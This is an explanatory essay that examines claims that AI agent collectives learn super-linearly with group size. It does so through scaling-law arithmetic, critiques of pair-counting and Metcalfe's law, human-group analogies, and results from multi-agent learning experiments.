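# Does collective learning among AI agents scale super-linearly? The claim, the evidence and the limits

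## What does the claim say, and what would count as super-linear?

In artificial intelligence, collective learning means that several agents learn and each can use what the others have learned. An agent is an AI system that acts over many steps towards a goal, now usually a language model with tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. IEEE's reference entry *Collective learning* describes two uses of the term. Agents may hold separate data and jointly produce one model, or they may keep their own models, built from different histories of tasks, and share knowledge so that each learns faster than it would alone. The subject gained practical importance in September 2026, when OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had worked together and solved a famous mathematical problem in a few days. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* discusses the announcement.

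Few people dispute that a group can know more than any one of its members, but they disagree about whether doubling the number of agents more than doubles what the group can do. The boldest claims come from people who build such systems. In *The hive mind hypothesis*, Taylor (2025) writes that the gain from shared discoveries is "not addition—it is multiplication" and expects a hundred-fold leap from it. His company, Memco, builds shared memory for agents, and he reports that agents with access to it solve problems 50% faster with 70% fewer tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write). He doesn't give the number of agents, so we can't tell from these figures how the gain grows with the group. In *The QIS Scaling Law*, Trevethan (2025) argues that collective intelligence grows with the square of the number of agents because the number of possible pairs grows that way.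 Andrea Soltoggio, quoted by Loughborough University, claims more cautiously that instant sharing across a network of learning machines will allow rapid responses to new threats.

In the strongest fair version of the claim, N agents work at the same time on related problems and share what they learn. Each lesson must pass a test, an experiment or a second agent's inspection before it enters the common store, so that most errors stay out. Every agent can then draw on what all the others have learned, which is supposed to make each of them more productive than it would be alone. If p(N) is what one member of a group of N contributes, the group achieves N × p(N), which grows faster than N exactly when p(N) rises with N. So the claim depends on whether the hundredth agent makes the other ninety-nine more productive, after accounting for the time they spend reading its notes and the mistakes it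 passes on to them.

Proponents sometimes call the checking "cross-validation", which is confusing because the term already has a different meaning in statistics. In statistical cross-validation, an analyst divides a data set into, for example, five parts, fits a model on four of them, measures its error on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has served once as the test. In peer checking, another agent looks at a piece of work and gives a verdict. Both occur in *Avalon-M1*, in which Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to act as a small company where a CEO agent hires up to eight specialists. On a data-science task, the agents posted cross-validation scores for their models to a message board. Separately, the researchers counted messages in which one agent judged another's work, and the share of companies with at least one such review rose from 40% to 67%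 over training. Unlike a cross-validation score, which is measured on data the model has not fitted, a review depends on the reviewer's judgement. In this experiment the reviewer and author run on the same weights, so the reviewer may well overlook mistakes that the author is prone to make.

### Four ways to share

The most direct channel is the model's weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (Hinton, 2023) describes thousands of identical agents that each look at a different data set and then average their weight changes, so every copy benefits from all the data. This works because the copies are identical; averaging the weights of two differently built networks would produce nonsense.

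Agents can also hand over raw experience, the records from which they learned, and leave the recipient to draw its own lessons. A small case occurs in an experiment by Ge, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Lightweight Learner for Shared Knowledge Lifelong Learning*. Their agents learn to sort pictures, each agent its own subjects, and in one version they send each other some of their training images, so that a recipient can work out which subject a new picture belongs to. (The skill itself travels as a small set of weights.)

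Agents share written lessons and skills through a store that they can all read and add to. In *OpenKAGE* (2026), each agent has its own game world and never meets the others. It acts during the day by writing programs and reflects at night, and the other agents can use any skill it has written the next morning. Every few days, the group merges its conclusions into a common knowledge graph, a network of linked statements, and no agent starts the next day until the merge is finished.

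The last channel is live messages sent during the work. In one of the software projects that Zarov and colleagues set, a specialist posted to a channel that the team's decompression code could not yet handle two kinds of compressed block, and offered to write the missing part. Such a message can save a colleague an hour, but it lasts only as long as the recipient's working context unless somebody saves it in the shared store or a model learns it in later training.

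### The scaling exponent

The usual way to make "faster than the number of agents" precise is a power law:

R(N) = R(1) × N^a

R(N) is the result that N agents achieve on the chosen measure, and a is the scaling exponent. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the law is a straight line with slope a. Growth is linear when a = 1 and super-linear when a > 1. The table shows the result as a multiple of what one agent achieves.

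| Exponent a | 2 agents | 10 agents | 100 agents | Per agent, in a group of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 4 | 16 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 2.3 | 16 | 251 | 2.5 |

With an exponent of 1.2, each agent in a group of a hundred is about two and a half times as productive as it would be alone. With an exponent of 0.6, each is about a sixth as productive, though the group still does about sixteen times the work of a single agent. The lower value is realistic. Toby Ord, of Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, estimates an exponent between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Understanding AI. The table also shows why small experiments settle little. Two agents would do 2 times the work of one under linear growth and 2.3 times with an exponent of 1.2, a difference that noise can easily hide.

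The exponent also depends on what N counts. Zarov and colleagues fitted their exponents to the number of specialists, from one to eight, and left out the CEO. Over that range the number of specialists grows by a factor of 8, but the whole company grows from two agents to nine, a factor of 4.5. They calculate that output exactly proportional to the size of the whole company would give an exponent of about 0.73 in their fit.

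Nor is there any guarantee that the exponent stays put as the group grows. Hamann and Reina (2020), in *Scalability in Computing and Robotics*, review several older laws from parallel computing, of which the best known is Amdahl's:

S(N) = N / (1 + σ(N − 1))

S is the speed-up and σ is the share of the work that cannot run in parallel. If σ = 0.1, two processors give a speed-up of 1.82, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.86. Going from 50 processors to 100 raises the speed-up only from 8.5 to 9.2, an exponent of 0.11, and no number of processors can raise it above 10. Neil Gunther's extension of the law adds a term to the denominator, κN(N − 1), for keeping every unit in step with every other. With this term, adding units beyond a certain number makes the system slower. His formula yields super-linear growth only if σ is negative, which Hamann and Reina interpret as synergy between the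 units. An exponent therefore holds only for the range of group sizes over which it was measured, and extending it from eight agents to ten thousand is a guess.

### What is supposed to grow?

The formula leaves open what R stands for, and much of the disagreement about super-linearity starts here.

Total output is the easiest measure to count and to inflate. In the companies of Zarov and colleagues, lines of code, a rough proxy for work, grew as N^0.41 overall, as N^0.66 on open-ended tasks and as N^0.31 on tasks with a single answer or a fixed specification. Reads of the shared archive, which reflect how much the agents consulted one another, grew as N^1.13. Activity can also grow super-linearly in human groups. For a set of online science projects, *A collaborative path to scientific discovery* (2021) measures productivity by the number of posts, and finds that it grows as the number of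 users to the power 1.46. But people post more when there is somebody to reply to, and an exciting day probably attracts both more users and more posts from each, so this exponent doesn't show that the science advanced at that rate.

Speed-up is the time one agent needs for a result divided by the time N agents need for the same result. It is easily confused with accuracy and with the number of distinct things known, but the picture-sorting experiment of Ge and colleagues gives a separate figure for each. Fifty-one agents learned two tasks each, out of 102, and then broadcast what they had learned, so that every agent could do all 102. The speed-up over a single agent that learned the tasks in sequence was above 0.99N, or just over fifty-fold, which is an exponent barely below 1. This figure is idealised, because it comes from a count of arithmetic operations, with a nominal amount added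 for each byte sent and the training work split evenly. Average accuracy was the same with 51 agents as with one (68.9% in one version), which is an exponent of zero. In the time one agent takes to learn two tasks, the group covers 102 distinct ones, which is an exponent of 1.

Adding up what each agent knows gives an exponent of 2 for the same experiment. The 51 agents know 102 tasks each, for a total of 5,202, while the lone learner knows 2, so the ratio is 51 squared. This sum counts every lesson 51 times. The extra copies are useful to someone who needs 51 competent workers in 51 places, but the lone learner is software and can be copied too. Counted the same way, 51 copies of it would hold 102 task skills, which brings the ratio back to 51.

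Accuracy is a special case, because it cannot exceed 100%. An agent that gets 60% of its answers right would have to reach 120% with one partner for growth to be even linear. A weaker start only postpones the trouble. On a set of hard olympiad proofs, the model of Zarov and colleagues scored 23.8% alone and 39.0% as a company with eight hires. A power law through those two points has an exponent of about 0.22 and would pass 100% at around 600 agents. Scores of this kind tend instead to follow an S-shaped or saturating curve, such as the one the same researchers fitted to scores over time on long engineering tasks:

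S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time at which the score reaches half the ceiling, and β sets the shape of the curve. The formula is very nearly a power law for times far below t_mid, and the curve is flat for times far above it. If accuracy depends on the number of agents in a similar way, a straight line on logarithmic axes at small N is weak evidence of how accuracy changes at larger N. Error rates are often more informative than accuracy. For example, when accuracy rises from 90% to 99%, a relative gain of 10%, the error rate falls from 10% to 1%.

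The hardest problem a group can solve is the measure that fits the formula worst. Hamann and Reina cite an experiment in which three physically joined robots crossed a gap that one robot could not. Because one robot's result is zero, no exponent can describe the increase. Such cases are the best evidence that a group can differ in kind from its members, but they don't show that thirty robots would cross a wider gap. A group can also accumulate a great deal while its best single product is unremarkable. Subhadeep Pal, Fiona Wang and Markus Buehler built simulated societies of language-model agents. In a passage quoted by Downes (2026) in *SwarmWorld*, they concluded that interaction helped most when success meant building and maintaining a whole stock of technology, and less when the aim was to find "one record-setting object".

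### Compared with what?

A common test of collective intelligence is whether a group does better than its best member working alone, as the formal definition in *Superminds Test* (2026) requires. A hundred agents would pass this test by doing only 1% better than the best of them. Judging scaling requires a comparison that accounts for how much the agents cost and how long they took. Three such comparisons are in common use.

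The first comparison is with one agent that works for the same clock time. It is the right one when speed matters most, but it favors the group, which has used N times the computation. The second gives one agent the same budget of computation, money or tokens as the whole team, and so tests whether a single agent could have used those resources as well. The third is with N agents that do not share. They have the same resources and clock time as the team, and differ only in that they never read each other's outputs, as *Superminds Test* describes it. Only this comparison isolates the effect of sharing. Zarov and colleagues ran all three, using a selector to pick an answer from the eight agents that worked separately.

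In an invented example, the choice of comparison determines whether a group counts as super-linear. One agent looks for faults in a large program. It finds 4 on its first day and keeps notes, which help it find 8 on every later day. Ten such agents with a shared store find 60 different faults in a single day. Compared with one agent working for one day, the group has 15 times the result from ten times the agents, which is a super-linear exponent of 1.18. At matched budget, the single agent works for ten days and finds 76 faults, so the group does worse. Measured as speed-up, the group is sub-linear, because the single agent needs eight days to find 60 faults, which gives the ten agents a speed-up of 8 and an exponent of 0.90. Ten agents that did not share would have found at most 40 different faults in a day, so sharing raised the total by at least half. The first comparison gave a super-linear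 figure because a learner improves as its notes accumulate, and the single agent was stopped after one day, before its notes could help.

Real experiments show this dependence on timing. *Sharing Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Knowledge via Modulating Masks* (2023) compares groups of 4 and 12 agents with a single agent on a sequence of 16 tasks. Early in training, a group of n agents reached roughly n times the single agent's performance. The advantage then shrank steadily as the single agent slowly learned all the tasks.

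Computer scientists have long argued over whether N processors can give a speed-up greater than N. A single processor can in principle imitate N processors by taking their turns one after another, so a super-linear speed-up would only show that the single processor had been running a bad program. Hamann and Reina accept this for what they call pure units, which add only computing power. They point out that real processors also bring their own fast memory, and that with enough processors the whole task fits into that memory and runs faster. An agent is also a combined unit, because it adds both computation and another context window, the limited amount of text a language model can take into account at one time. The added context is a possible mechanism for super-linear scaling that the old objection does not rule out, though a single agent that keeps good notes may get around the same limit.

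## Why might shared knowledge grow faster than the number of agents?

Each new agent brings its own context window and whatever it has learned, and the other agents can copy those lessons with almost no effort. Most arguments for super-linear scaling start from this fact. Economists would call the lessons non-rival goods because each one stays just as useful to its discoverer after a thousand other agents have received it, whereas an hour of computing time can serve only one agent.

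Geoffrey Hinton, who did fundamental work on how neural networks learn, attributes the breadth of chatbots' knowledge to sharing between digital copies. An analog computer learns to exploit the quirks of its own circuits, so its knowledge is lost when the hardware fails unless a newer machine has slowly learned to imitate it. Digital copies avoid this slow teaching by averaging their weight changes. In remarks that MIT Sloan reported, Hinton said that whenever one model learns something, all the others know it. According to him, this sharing is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

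These statements don't by themselves imply super-linear growth. Even when no two agents learn the same thing, as in the picture-sorting experiment, each agent's knowledge grows only in proportion to the number of agents. The exponent rises above 1 only when we multiply that knowledge by the number of agents that use it.

Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) built a theory of economic growth on that multiplication. A firm that opens a second factory identical to its first needs new machines and workers but can use the same designs, so it doubles its output without inventing anything. If it also improves the designs, output more than doubles. For agents, let A be the knowledge available to each of them, and suppose that each agent's output is proportional to A. The output of N agents is then proportional to N × A. If A grows as N^b, output grows as N^(1 + b), which is super-linear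 for any positive b. The reasoning is valid, so the dispute is about how fast A grows as agents join and whether each agent has a use for all of it.

### Overlapping discoveries

A small model shows how much depends on those two points. Suppose that 1,000 useful lessons exist and that each agent, searching independently, finds any given lesson with probability 0.05. One agent misses a given lesson with probability 0.95, and N agents all miss it with probability 0.95^N. If every agent shares everything it finds, the expected number of distinct lessons in the shared store is

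D(N) = 1000 × (1 − 0.95^N)

| Agents | Distinct lessons known to each | Multiple of one agent | Total use (agents × lessons known) | Multiple of one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 | 50 | 1 |
| 10 | 401 | 8 | 4,013 | 80 |
| 100 | 994 | 20 | 99,408 | 1,988 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |

What each agent knows grows 8-fold with ten agents and 20-fold with a hundred. This growth is sub-linear, and it can go little further because the store by then holds nearly every lesson. The second agent to join adds 47.5 new lessons on average, the tenth about 32, and the hundredth about a third of one. Economists who study research allow for this kind of duplication with a parallelisation exponent below 1. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Confronting the Limits of Networks* calls this effect saturation and lists it among the things that slow down networks whose members share goods,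 such as song files.

Total use, by contrast, grows 80-fold with ten agents and about 2,000-fold with a hundred. Its exponent is 1.90 between one agent and ten, 1.39 between ten and a hundred, and 1.00 between a hundred and a thousand. So total use grows super-linearly until the lessons run out, and after that each new agent adds only one more user.

The figures for total use hold only if every agent needs every lesson. A fault in a program that all the agents share needs only one repair, so for such lessons the relevant column is the one for distinct lessons. If each agent needed a random tenth of the lessons, the totals would fall to a tenth but grow just as fast. But needs are seldom random, since an agent mostly learns about the work it does. Suppose instead that the lessons fall into ten specialties of 100 lessons each, and that each agent needs only the lessons of its own specialty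 and finds half of them by itself. Ten agents, one in each specialty, then gain nothing from one another, and their total useful knowledge is exactly ten times that of one agent. With a hundred agents, ten in each specialty, the total is 200 times that of one agent, an exponent of 1.15. This growth is still super-linear, but the total is only 2 times what linear growth would give, compared with 20 times in the original model.

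It is again fairer to compare the group with copies of a lone learner. A hundred copies of one agent would make 5,000 uses of its 50 lessons, so the group's advantage shrinks to 20-fold, and the group has done 100 times as much searching to get it.

The model overstates how much the group learns because it assumes that all lessons are equally easy to find. If an agent had a 0.09 probability of finding each lesson in one half and 0.01 for each in the other half, one agent would still find 50, but ten would find 353 between them, and a hundred would find 817. Agents that run on the same AI model and see the same data may find far more of the same lessons, and in the extreme case all hundred find the same 50. Hinton's copies avoid much of this overlap because each one looks at different data.

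### Counting pairs

A bolder argument is based on the number of connections between agents. Taylor, whose company sells shared memory, writes that when n agents share discoveries "the potential learning rate increases by n²", but offers no derivation or test. Trevethan gives the most detailed version in *QIS Protocol* (QIS stands for Quadratic Intelligence Swarm). In his main example, each cancer patient's phone holds a short numerical profile of the illness, looks up phones with similar profiles and computes which treatments worked best for their owners. N agents form N(N − 1)/2 possible pairs, each of which Trevethan calls a "synthesis opportunity". A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs and a thousand form 499,500, and from this he concludes that intelligence grows quadratically.

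The arithmetic is right, but the proof uses the number of possible pairs as its measure of intelligence and then counts the pairs. No step connects this number to how well the agents perform.

The same idea has a long history in telecommunications, where Metcalfe's law holds that a network's value is proportional to the square of the number of its users. In *Metcalfe's Law Recurses Down the Long Tail of Social Networking*, Metcalfe dates the law to a slide he used around 1980 to promote Ethernet, the networking technology he invented. During the internet boom, the law seemed to justify growth at any price, because costs would presumably rise only in proportion to the number of users. *Metcalfe's Law Is Wrong* (2006) summarizes an IEEE Spectrum article in which Bob Briscoe, Andrew Odlyzko and Benjamin Tilly attacked the law.

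Their main objection goes back to a paper in which Odlyzko and Tilly (2005) proposed that value grows as n log n. The mistake, in words quoted by The Kurzweil Library's *Researchers* (2005), is to assume that "all connections or all groups are equally valuable". Most people would pay a good deal to reach their family and almost nothing to reach a random stranger. Suppose that each user ranks all the others and that the k-th most valuable contact is worth 1/k as much as the first, a pattern known as Zipf's law. One user's contacts are then worth

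1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1) ≈ ln n

and the whole network is worth about n ln n. The difference is large in practice. When two networks of 1,048,576 members each merge, their combined value doubles under Metcalfe's law. Under n log n it rises by 5%, because the logarithm to base 2 goes from 20 to 21.

The critics' formula, n ln n, is slightly super-linear, with a growth exponent of about 1.22 around a hundred members and about 1.11 around ten thousand. This result depends on how much each contact is assumed to be worth. If the k-th contact is worth 1/k², a member's contacts can never be worth more than 1.65 in total, however many members join, and the value of the network grows linearly. A referee of the IEEE Spectrum article objected, in *On the refutation of Metcalfe's law*, that junk and an unmanageable number of serious messages can eventually make a network less valuable as it grows.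 According to MIT Sloan Management Review, Metcalfe once conceded that his law may be optimistic for very large networks.

Van Hove (2014) found a flaw in one argument made by critics of Metcalfe's law, about when networks of unequal size should interconnect, but treated the choice of growth law as an empirical question. In one analysis, the data fit even faster growth than Metcalfe's law predicts. Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Facebook and Tencent Data Fit a Cube Law Better than Metcalfe's Law*, compared annual revenue with the number of monthly users, n. For Facebook from 2004 to 2020, the typical error of the fit was 14.3% with n log n, 5.7% with n² (Metcalfe's law) and 2.6% with n³.

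But revenue is a poor measure of what users gain from one another. Facebook's revenue per user rose from about $6 in 2013 to about $31 in 2020, when nearly all of its revenue came from advertising. A better advertising business would raise revenue per user even if users gained nothing more from one another. Tencent's users declined slightly from 2018 to 2019 while its revenue rose from $45 billion to $54 billion, which no law that depends only on the number of users can explain. Zhang and Xu suggest that the value created by each user, or the share of it that the company turns into revenue, may have changed. They also found that costs grew as the cube of the number of users.

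Counting pairs also overstates what agents gain from sharing lessons, because it includes pairs of agents that have found the same lesson and have nothing to teach each other. When agents pool observations, as the phones do, each extra match adds less than the one before. The sampling error of an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases, so an estimate from 800 similar patients is only four times as precise as one from 50.

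Defenders of QIS accept part of this. Trevethan calls the pair count a "theoretical maximum" and estimates that 5–10% of pairs are relevant in a specialized network and 0.1–2% in a general one. In *Is QIS Protocol Provably Impossible?*, Rory divides N agents into C equal clusters, each working on one problem, and counts only pairs within a cluster. That leaves N²/(2C) − N/2 pairs, which is still quadratic in N if the number of problems stays fixed. He adds that communication grows only as N log N, since each agent needs one short query to find its cluster.

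Sending a query takes little work, but the agent must also read the replies. To use every pair in its cluster, each agent has to read about N/C reports, so the whole group reads about N²/C. This may be practical for phones that average a few numbers, but language-model agents would have to read the reports as text, and their context windows don't grow with the group. If each agent reads only a limited number of reports, the reading stays manageable, but the number of pairs in use no longer grows quadratically.

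Trevethan's own figures also imply slower than quadratic growth. He expects a patient's query to find 50 similar cases among 1,000 patients, 200 among 10,000 and 800 among 100,000. The number of matched pairs then grows 40-fold for every ten-fold increase in patients, an exponent of 1.6. He puts the accuracy of the resulting recommendations at 72%, 89% and 94%, but describes no test that produced these numbers. Even if these accuracies are correct, the improvement is far from quadratic. From 1,000 to 100,000 patients, the number of possible pairs grows 10,000-fold, while the error rate falls from 28% to 6%, a factor of less than 5.

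No experiment in Trevethan's published account supports the claim that intelligence grows as N². In a simulation with 100,000 nodes, the "measured" number of syntheses is 4,999,950,000, which is exactly the number of possible pairs and confirms only that the program counts pairs correctly. Another simulation improved outcomes for some groups of invented cancer patients by 15–40%, but it used a single network size, so it can't show how the benefit scales. Trevethan writes that the simulations check the implementation and aren't meant to justify the law, and that the benefit in each application remains to be measured. *5 Trillion to 1* (Trevethan, 2026) also describes a "hostile evaluation" in which a simulated panel of experts declared themselves 100% certain that he was right. Their agreement is not evidence of how well a network of agents performs.

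### Recombining ideas

Pairs of ideas are a better reason to expect faster growth than pairs of agents, because two ideas can produce a third that neither contains. Recombination also removes the fixed ceiling of the 1,000-lesson model. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) models researchers who create new ideas by combining old ones, much as plant breeders cross varieties. A stock of A ideas offers A(A − 1)/2 pairs. Each successful combination joins the stock and can be paired with every idea already in it, so the number of possible new ideas eventually outgrows any exponential curve.

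If nothing else mattered, a group that pooled its ideas would have a very large advantage. In the 1,000-lesson model, one agent's 50 lessons form 1,225 pairs. The 401 lessons of ten agents form 80,200 pairs, about 65 times as many, and the 994 lessons of a hundred agents form 493,521.

But someone has to test the combinations, and Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth may be our capacity to turn potential ideas into usable ones. Suppose that each agent can test 20 pairs a day and that one pair in a hundred yields a new lesson. The lone agent has enough pairs for at least two months of work, ten agents have enough for over a year, and a hundred agents have enough for about eight months. No agent runs out of pairs during the first two months, so the three groups find 0.2, 2 and 20 new lessons a day, which is exactly linear growth. The larger pool of combinations makes no difference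 as long as testing is the bottleneck.

A larger pool of pairs helps if agents can recognize promising ones before testing them, because it contains better candidates. How much better depends on how the value of ideas is distributed. If it follows a bell curve, the best of 1,225 pairs is on average about 3.3 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 493,521 is about 4.7 above, a modest improvement for 400 times as many candidates. If a few combinations are far more valuable than all the others, the improvement can be much larger. Recombination therefore gives the most support to super-linear growth in fields where great ideas are rare and agents can spot them with little effort. If every candidate needs a week in a laboratory, the number of laboratories matters more than the size of the pool.

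### Cities and programming teams

Human societies are the usual evidence that groups can achieve more than their members could separately. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organization and owed little to better individual brains. Language let knowledge accumulate over generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do things that no official in them fully understood. They expect AI to continue this pattern, with intelligence "growing like a city" as agents copy themselves, divide up a task and recombine the results.

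The essay gives no scaling exponent, and some of its evidence weakens the case for faster-than-linear growth. It reports that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 do better on hard problems because they simulate a debate between several points of view within a single chain of reasoning. If so, one agent can get some of the benefits of discussion on its own. Evans and colleagues also emphasize institutions with well-defined roles, such as courts and markets, which suggests that they don't expect adding more agents to be enough.

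Luís Bettencourt, José Lobo and colleagues measured how features of cities scale with population in *Growth, Innovation, Scaling, and the Pace of Life in Cities* (2007). In the United States, the number of new patents grew as population to the power 1.27, so a city twice the size of another would typically have 2.4 times as many. Total wages had an exponent of 1.12. Infrastructure was sub-linear, with an exponent of 0.77 for gasoline stations. The usual explanation is that people in large cities meet more often and exchange more ideas. Frequent contact also spreads harmful things, and the exponents for serious crime and new AIDS cases were 1.16 and 1.23. Agents that exchange lessons quickly could spread mistakes in the same way.

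It is less clear that city size causes the extra patents. The exponents come from comparing different cities at one time, and inventors may move to large cities because the research laboratories are already there. The results also depend on where researchers draw city boundaries. *Constructing Cities, Deconstructing Scaling Laws* (Elsa Arcaute and colleagues, 2015) tried many boundaries in England and Wales and found that most indicators grew linearly with population. Where growth wasn't linear, the exponent varied considerably with the boundary.

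Open-source software is a closer analogy to agents with a shared store, since programmers work in parallel on common code and anyone can reuse the result. *How Much Is the Whole Really More than the Sum of Its Parts?* (Didier Sornette, Thomas Maillart and Giuseppe Ghezzi, 2014) found that output grew on average as the number of active developers to the power 4/3, so doubling the developers multiplied output by about 2.5. The relation held from 5 developers to a few hundred, with wide variation between projects.

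Ingo Scholtes, Pavlin Mavrodiev and Frank Schweitzer (2016) came to the opposite conclusion in *From Aristotle to Ringelmann*. They analyzed 58 projects with more than 30,000 developers and 580,000 commits, the individual changes developers submit. Each member produced less in larger teams. They connect the decline to coordination. As a team grows, more of its members edit code that others have written, and productivity appears to fall more steeply in projects where this overlap grows faster.

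The studies probably disagree partly because they measure team size differently. If a team is defined as whoever is active, a busy period raises both the number of developers and the output of each, as with the posts in online science projects. Sornette and colleagues attribute their exponent to bursts of activity in which one contribution triggers others. Some of those later contributions will be real improvements and others will repair newly broken code, but a count of activity doesn't distinguish them. The study by Scholtes and colleagues seems the better guide to what happens when a project takes on more people, because it also identifies a plausible cause of the decline. Neither study assigned developers to teams at random, so a project's popularity or difficulty could affect both team size and how much each member contributes.

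## How much faster do machines learn when they pool experience?

Researchers who train machines can choose how many learners to run and whether they share, and then repeat the run, whereas nobody can assign inventors to cities at random. Several experiments have measured what learners gain by pooling raw experience, weights or gradients. (A gradient is the direction in which a learner's data would push its weights.) A few report speed-ups greater than the number of learners. The simplest case for working out what speed-up to expect is a group of agents that estimate an average.

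### Averaging independent data

Suppose that an agent wants to know how long a delivery route takes on average. Single trips vary around the true average with variance σ², which is the mean squared distance from it. If the agent averages n trips, the expected squared error of its estimate is σ²/n. If N agents drive the same route n times each and pool their records, they have nN trips between them, and the error is

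E = σ²/(nN)

An agent on its own needs σ²/E trips to bring the error down to E. When N agents pool their trips, each needs only σ²/(NE). They all drive at the same time, so the group finishes in one N-th of the time, which is a speed-up of N and a scaling exponent of exactly 1. *Towards Understanding Asynchronous Advantage Actor-critic* (2020) applies the same ratio to reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and reward. It divides the number of samples one worker needs by the number each of N workers needs.

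This best case assumes that sharing adds no overhead and that the agents' errors are independent. If ten agents sit in the same traffic jam, they learn little more together than one would alone. The gain also looks smaller if we compare accuracy after a fixed time. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so a hundred agents get only ten times closer to the truth than one agent does.

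Averaging gradients works on the same principle. When N copies of a neural network compute gradients from separate data, the average gradient has 1/N of the noise variance of a single copy's gradient. But the copies together still take only one step at a time. Once the average points reliably in the right direction, adding more copies hardly changes it, and the speed-up falls below N.

### When the tasks differ

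Agents seldom have exactly the same task. Let each agent have its own route, and let the true averages of the routes differ with variance τ². If an agent uses the group's average as the estimate for its own route, its expected squared error is

E(N) = σ²/(nN) + τ²(1 − 1/N)

Pooling reduces the first term, noise, but adds the second, the difference between the agent's own route and the average route. The table uses a noise variance of 1, ten trips per agent and a task variance of 0.02.

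| Agents | Same route | Different routes, plain average | Different routes, best weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.028 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.021 | 0.018 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.020 | 0.017 |

With a plain average, the error never falls below 0.020. Adding colleagues gives the agent a more precise estimate of how long the average route takes, but its own route differs from the average. Alone, it would need 36 trips to match the group of ten and 48 to match the group of a hundred, so the speed-ups are 3.6 and 4.8. It could reach 0.020 alone with 50 trips, so the speed-up can't exceed five, however many colleagues it has.

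Pooling can make agents less accurate as they make more trips. After 50 trips each, an agent does equally well with its own average or the group's, whatever the size of the group. After 100 trips each, an agent's own records give an error of 0.010, while the average of a hundred agents gives 0.020. An agent can avoid this by giving its own data extra weight, as in the last column. With very many other agents, the best mixture after ten trips each is one-sixth its own average and five-sixths the group's. An agent that weights its data this way never does worse by pooling, but it has to know how much the tasks differ, and the largest possible saving rises only from five-fold to six-fold.

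### Agents with separate tasks

SKILL, a system of picture-sorting agents built by Ge and colleagues, avoids this floor because its agents never average anything. They all carry the same fixed network, and for each task an agent trains only a small add-on. It then broadcasts the add-on and a statistical summary of the task's pictures, which together take up about 813 kilobytes per task in one version. The other agents store both unchanged. When a new picture arrives, a component called the task mapper compares it with the summaries and picks the add-on to use.

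USC Viterbi, the engineering school where the team works, reports that 102 agents with one task each cut the learning time by a factor of 101.5, after allowing for communication and consolidation. That is 99.5% of a perfect speed-up. There were only 102 tasks, so a further agent would have had none to learn. If the calculation follows the one for 51 agents, it assumes that the training work divides evenly. But the data sets average about 20,000 training images and can contain up to 54,000. If training time is proportional to the number of images, all the agents must wait for the one with the largest set, and a set of 54,000 would reduce the speed-up to about 38.

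The number of tasks, however, does affect the quality of the result. The task mapper is always right with one task and right 85% of the time with 102. Ge and colleagues fit a straight line to this decline. Extended to 500 tasks, the line gives an accuracy of only 35%, though they consider that many tasks realistic without changes to the system. Sharing doesn't cause the decline, because a single agent that had learned the same tasks would make the same mistakes.

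A speed-up so close to N also means that the agents didn't help one another learn. In a separate test, Ge and colleagues started new tasks from the add-ons for similar old ones. With three training images per class, starting from the add-on for house rooms raised accuracy on a set of indoor scenes from 52% to 71%. With the full training set, accuracy rose only from 86% to 89%, and for another pair of data sets, reusing the old add-on made no difference at three images per class. Such reuse could in principle push a speed-up above N. But agents that all start at once have no completed tasks to draw on, whereas a single agent that takes the tasks in sequence can reuse everything it has learned.

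*Policy Search, Retrieval, and Composition via Task Similarity in Collaborative Agentic Systems* (Nath, Peridis and colleagues, 2025) describes MOSAIC, a system in which agents pass skills to one another while they are still learning. Every agent has the same fixed network and learns a mask that determines which connections to switch on for its own task. From time to time, each agent sends out a summary of its recent experience, then requests masks only from agents whose tasks look similar and who currently earn more reward. It blends those masks with its own and continues to train the blend.

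In the main test, each of 28 agents had to find a path through its own branching tree of images, with a reward only at the end. The trees came from four unrelated sets of images, each with seven trees from two to eight levels deep. At eight levels, the chance of a reward was about one in 130 million. The sharing agents reached a total reward of 26.0 out of a possible 28, while the same agents without communication never got past 9.6. On average, the sharing agents failed 2 tasks and the isolated ones failed 18. Agents with shallow trees succeeded early, and their masks gave agents with slightly deeper trees a starting point.

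The sharing agents earned half the possible reward after 37 rounds of training, but the isolated agents never did, so this gain can't be expressed as a finite speed-up. Two further tests, each with 14 agents, showed more modest differences. When the agents had to find their way through a series of rooms, total reward stopped being negative after 132 rounds for the sharing agents and 176 for the isolated ones, a speed-up of 1.3. When they had to get around walls or lava, the isolated agents reached half the possible reward slightly sooner (87 rounds against 90) but took 291 rounds to reach three-quarters, compared with 119 for the sharing agents. Sharing seems to help most where hard tasks build on easy ones. The results give no scaling exponent, because the researchers compared sharing with isolation and didn't vary the size of the group on a fixed set of tasks.

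Nath and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. When agents accepted masks regardless of how similar the tasks were, the total reward fell from 26.0 to 20.1. We would expect this drop under the delivery model, since choosing similar tasks keeps τ² small. When agents ignored how well the sender was doing, they ended at 25.6 but took 71 rounds to reach the halfway point. The system normally gives an agent's own mask more weight the better the agent is doing. With a fixed half-and-half blend, the final reward was slightly higher (26.4), but performance dropped sharply after each exchange.

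### Pooled attempts at reasoning problems

Language models can share raw experience as plain text. *Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Passamani Andrade and colleagues, 2025) describes SAPO, a method developed at Gensyn, whose software links volunteers' computers into a training network. The paper's controlled experiment used reinforcement learning to train eight copies of a small model, with half a billion parameters, on puzzles in arithmetic, logic and similar subjects. For each question, a copy wrote eight answers, and a program marked them. Another copy could then train on those answers as if they were its own.

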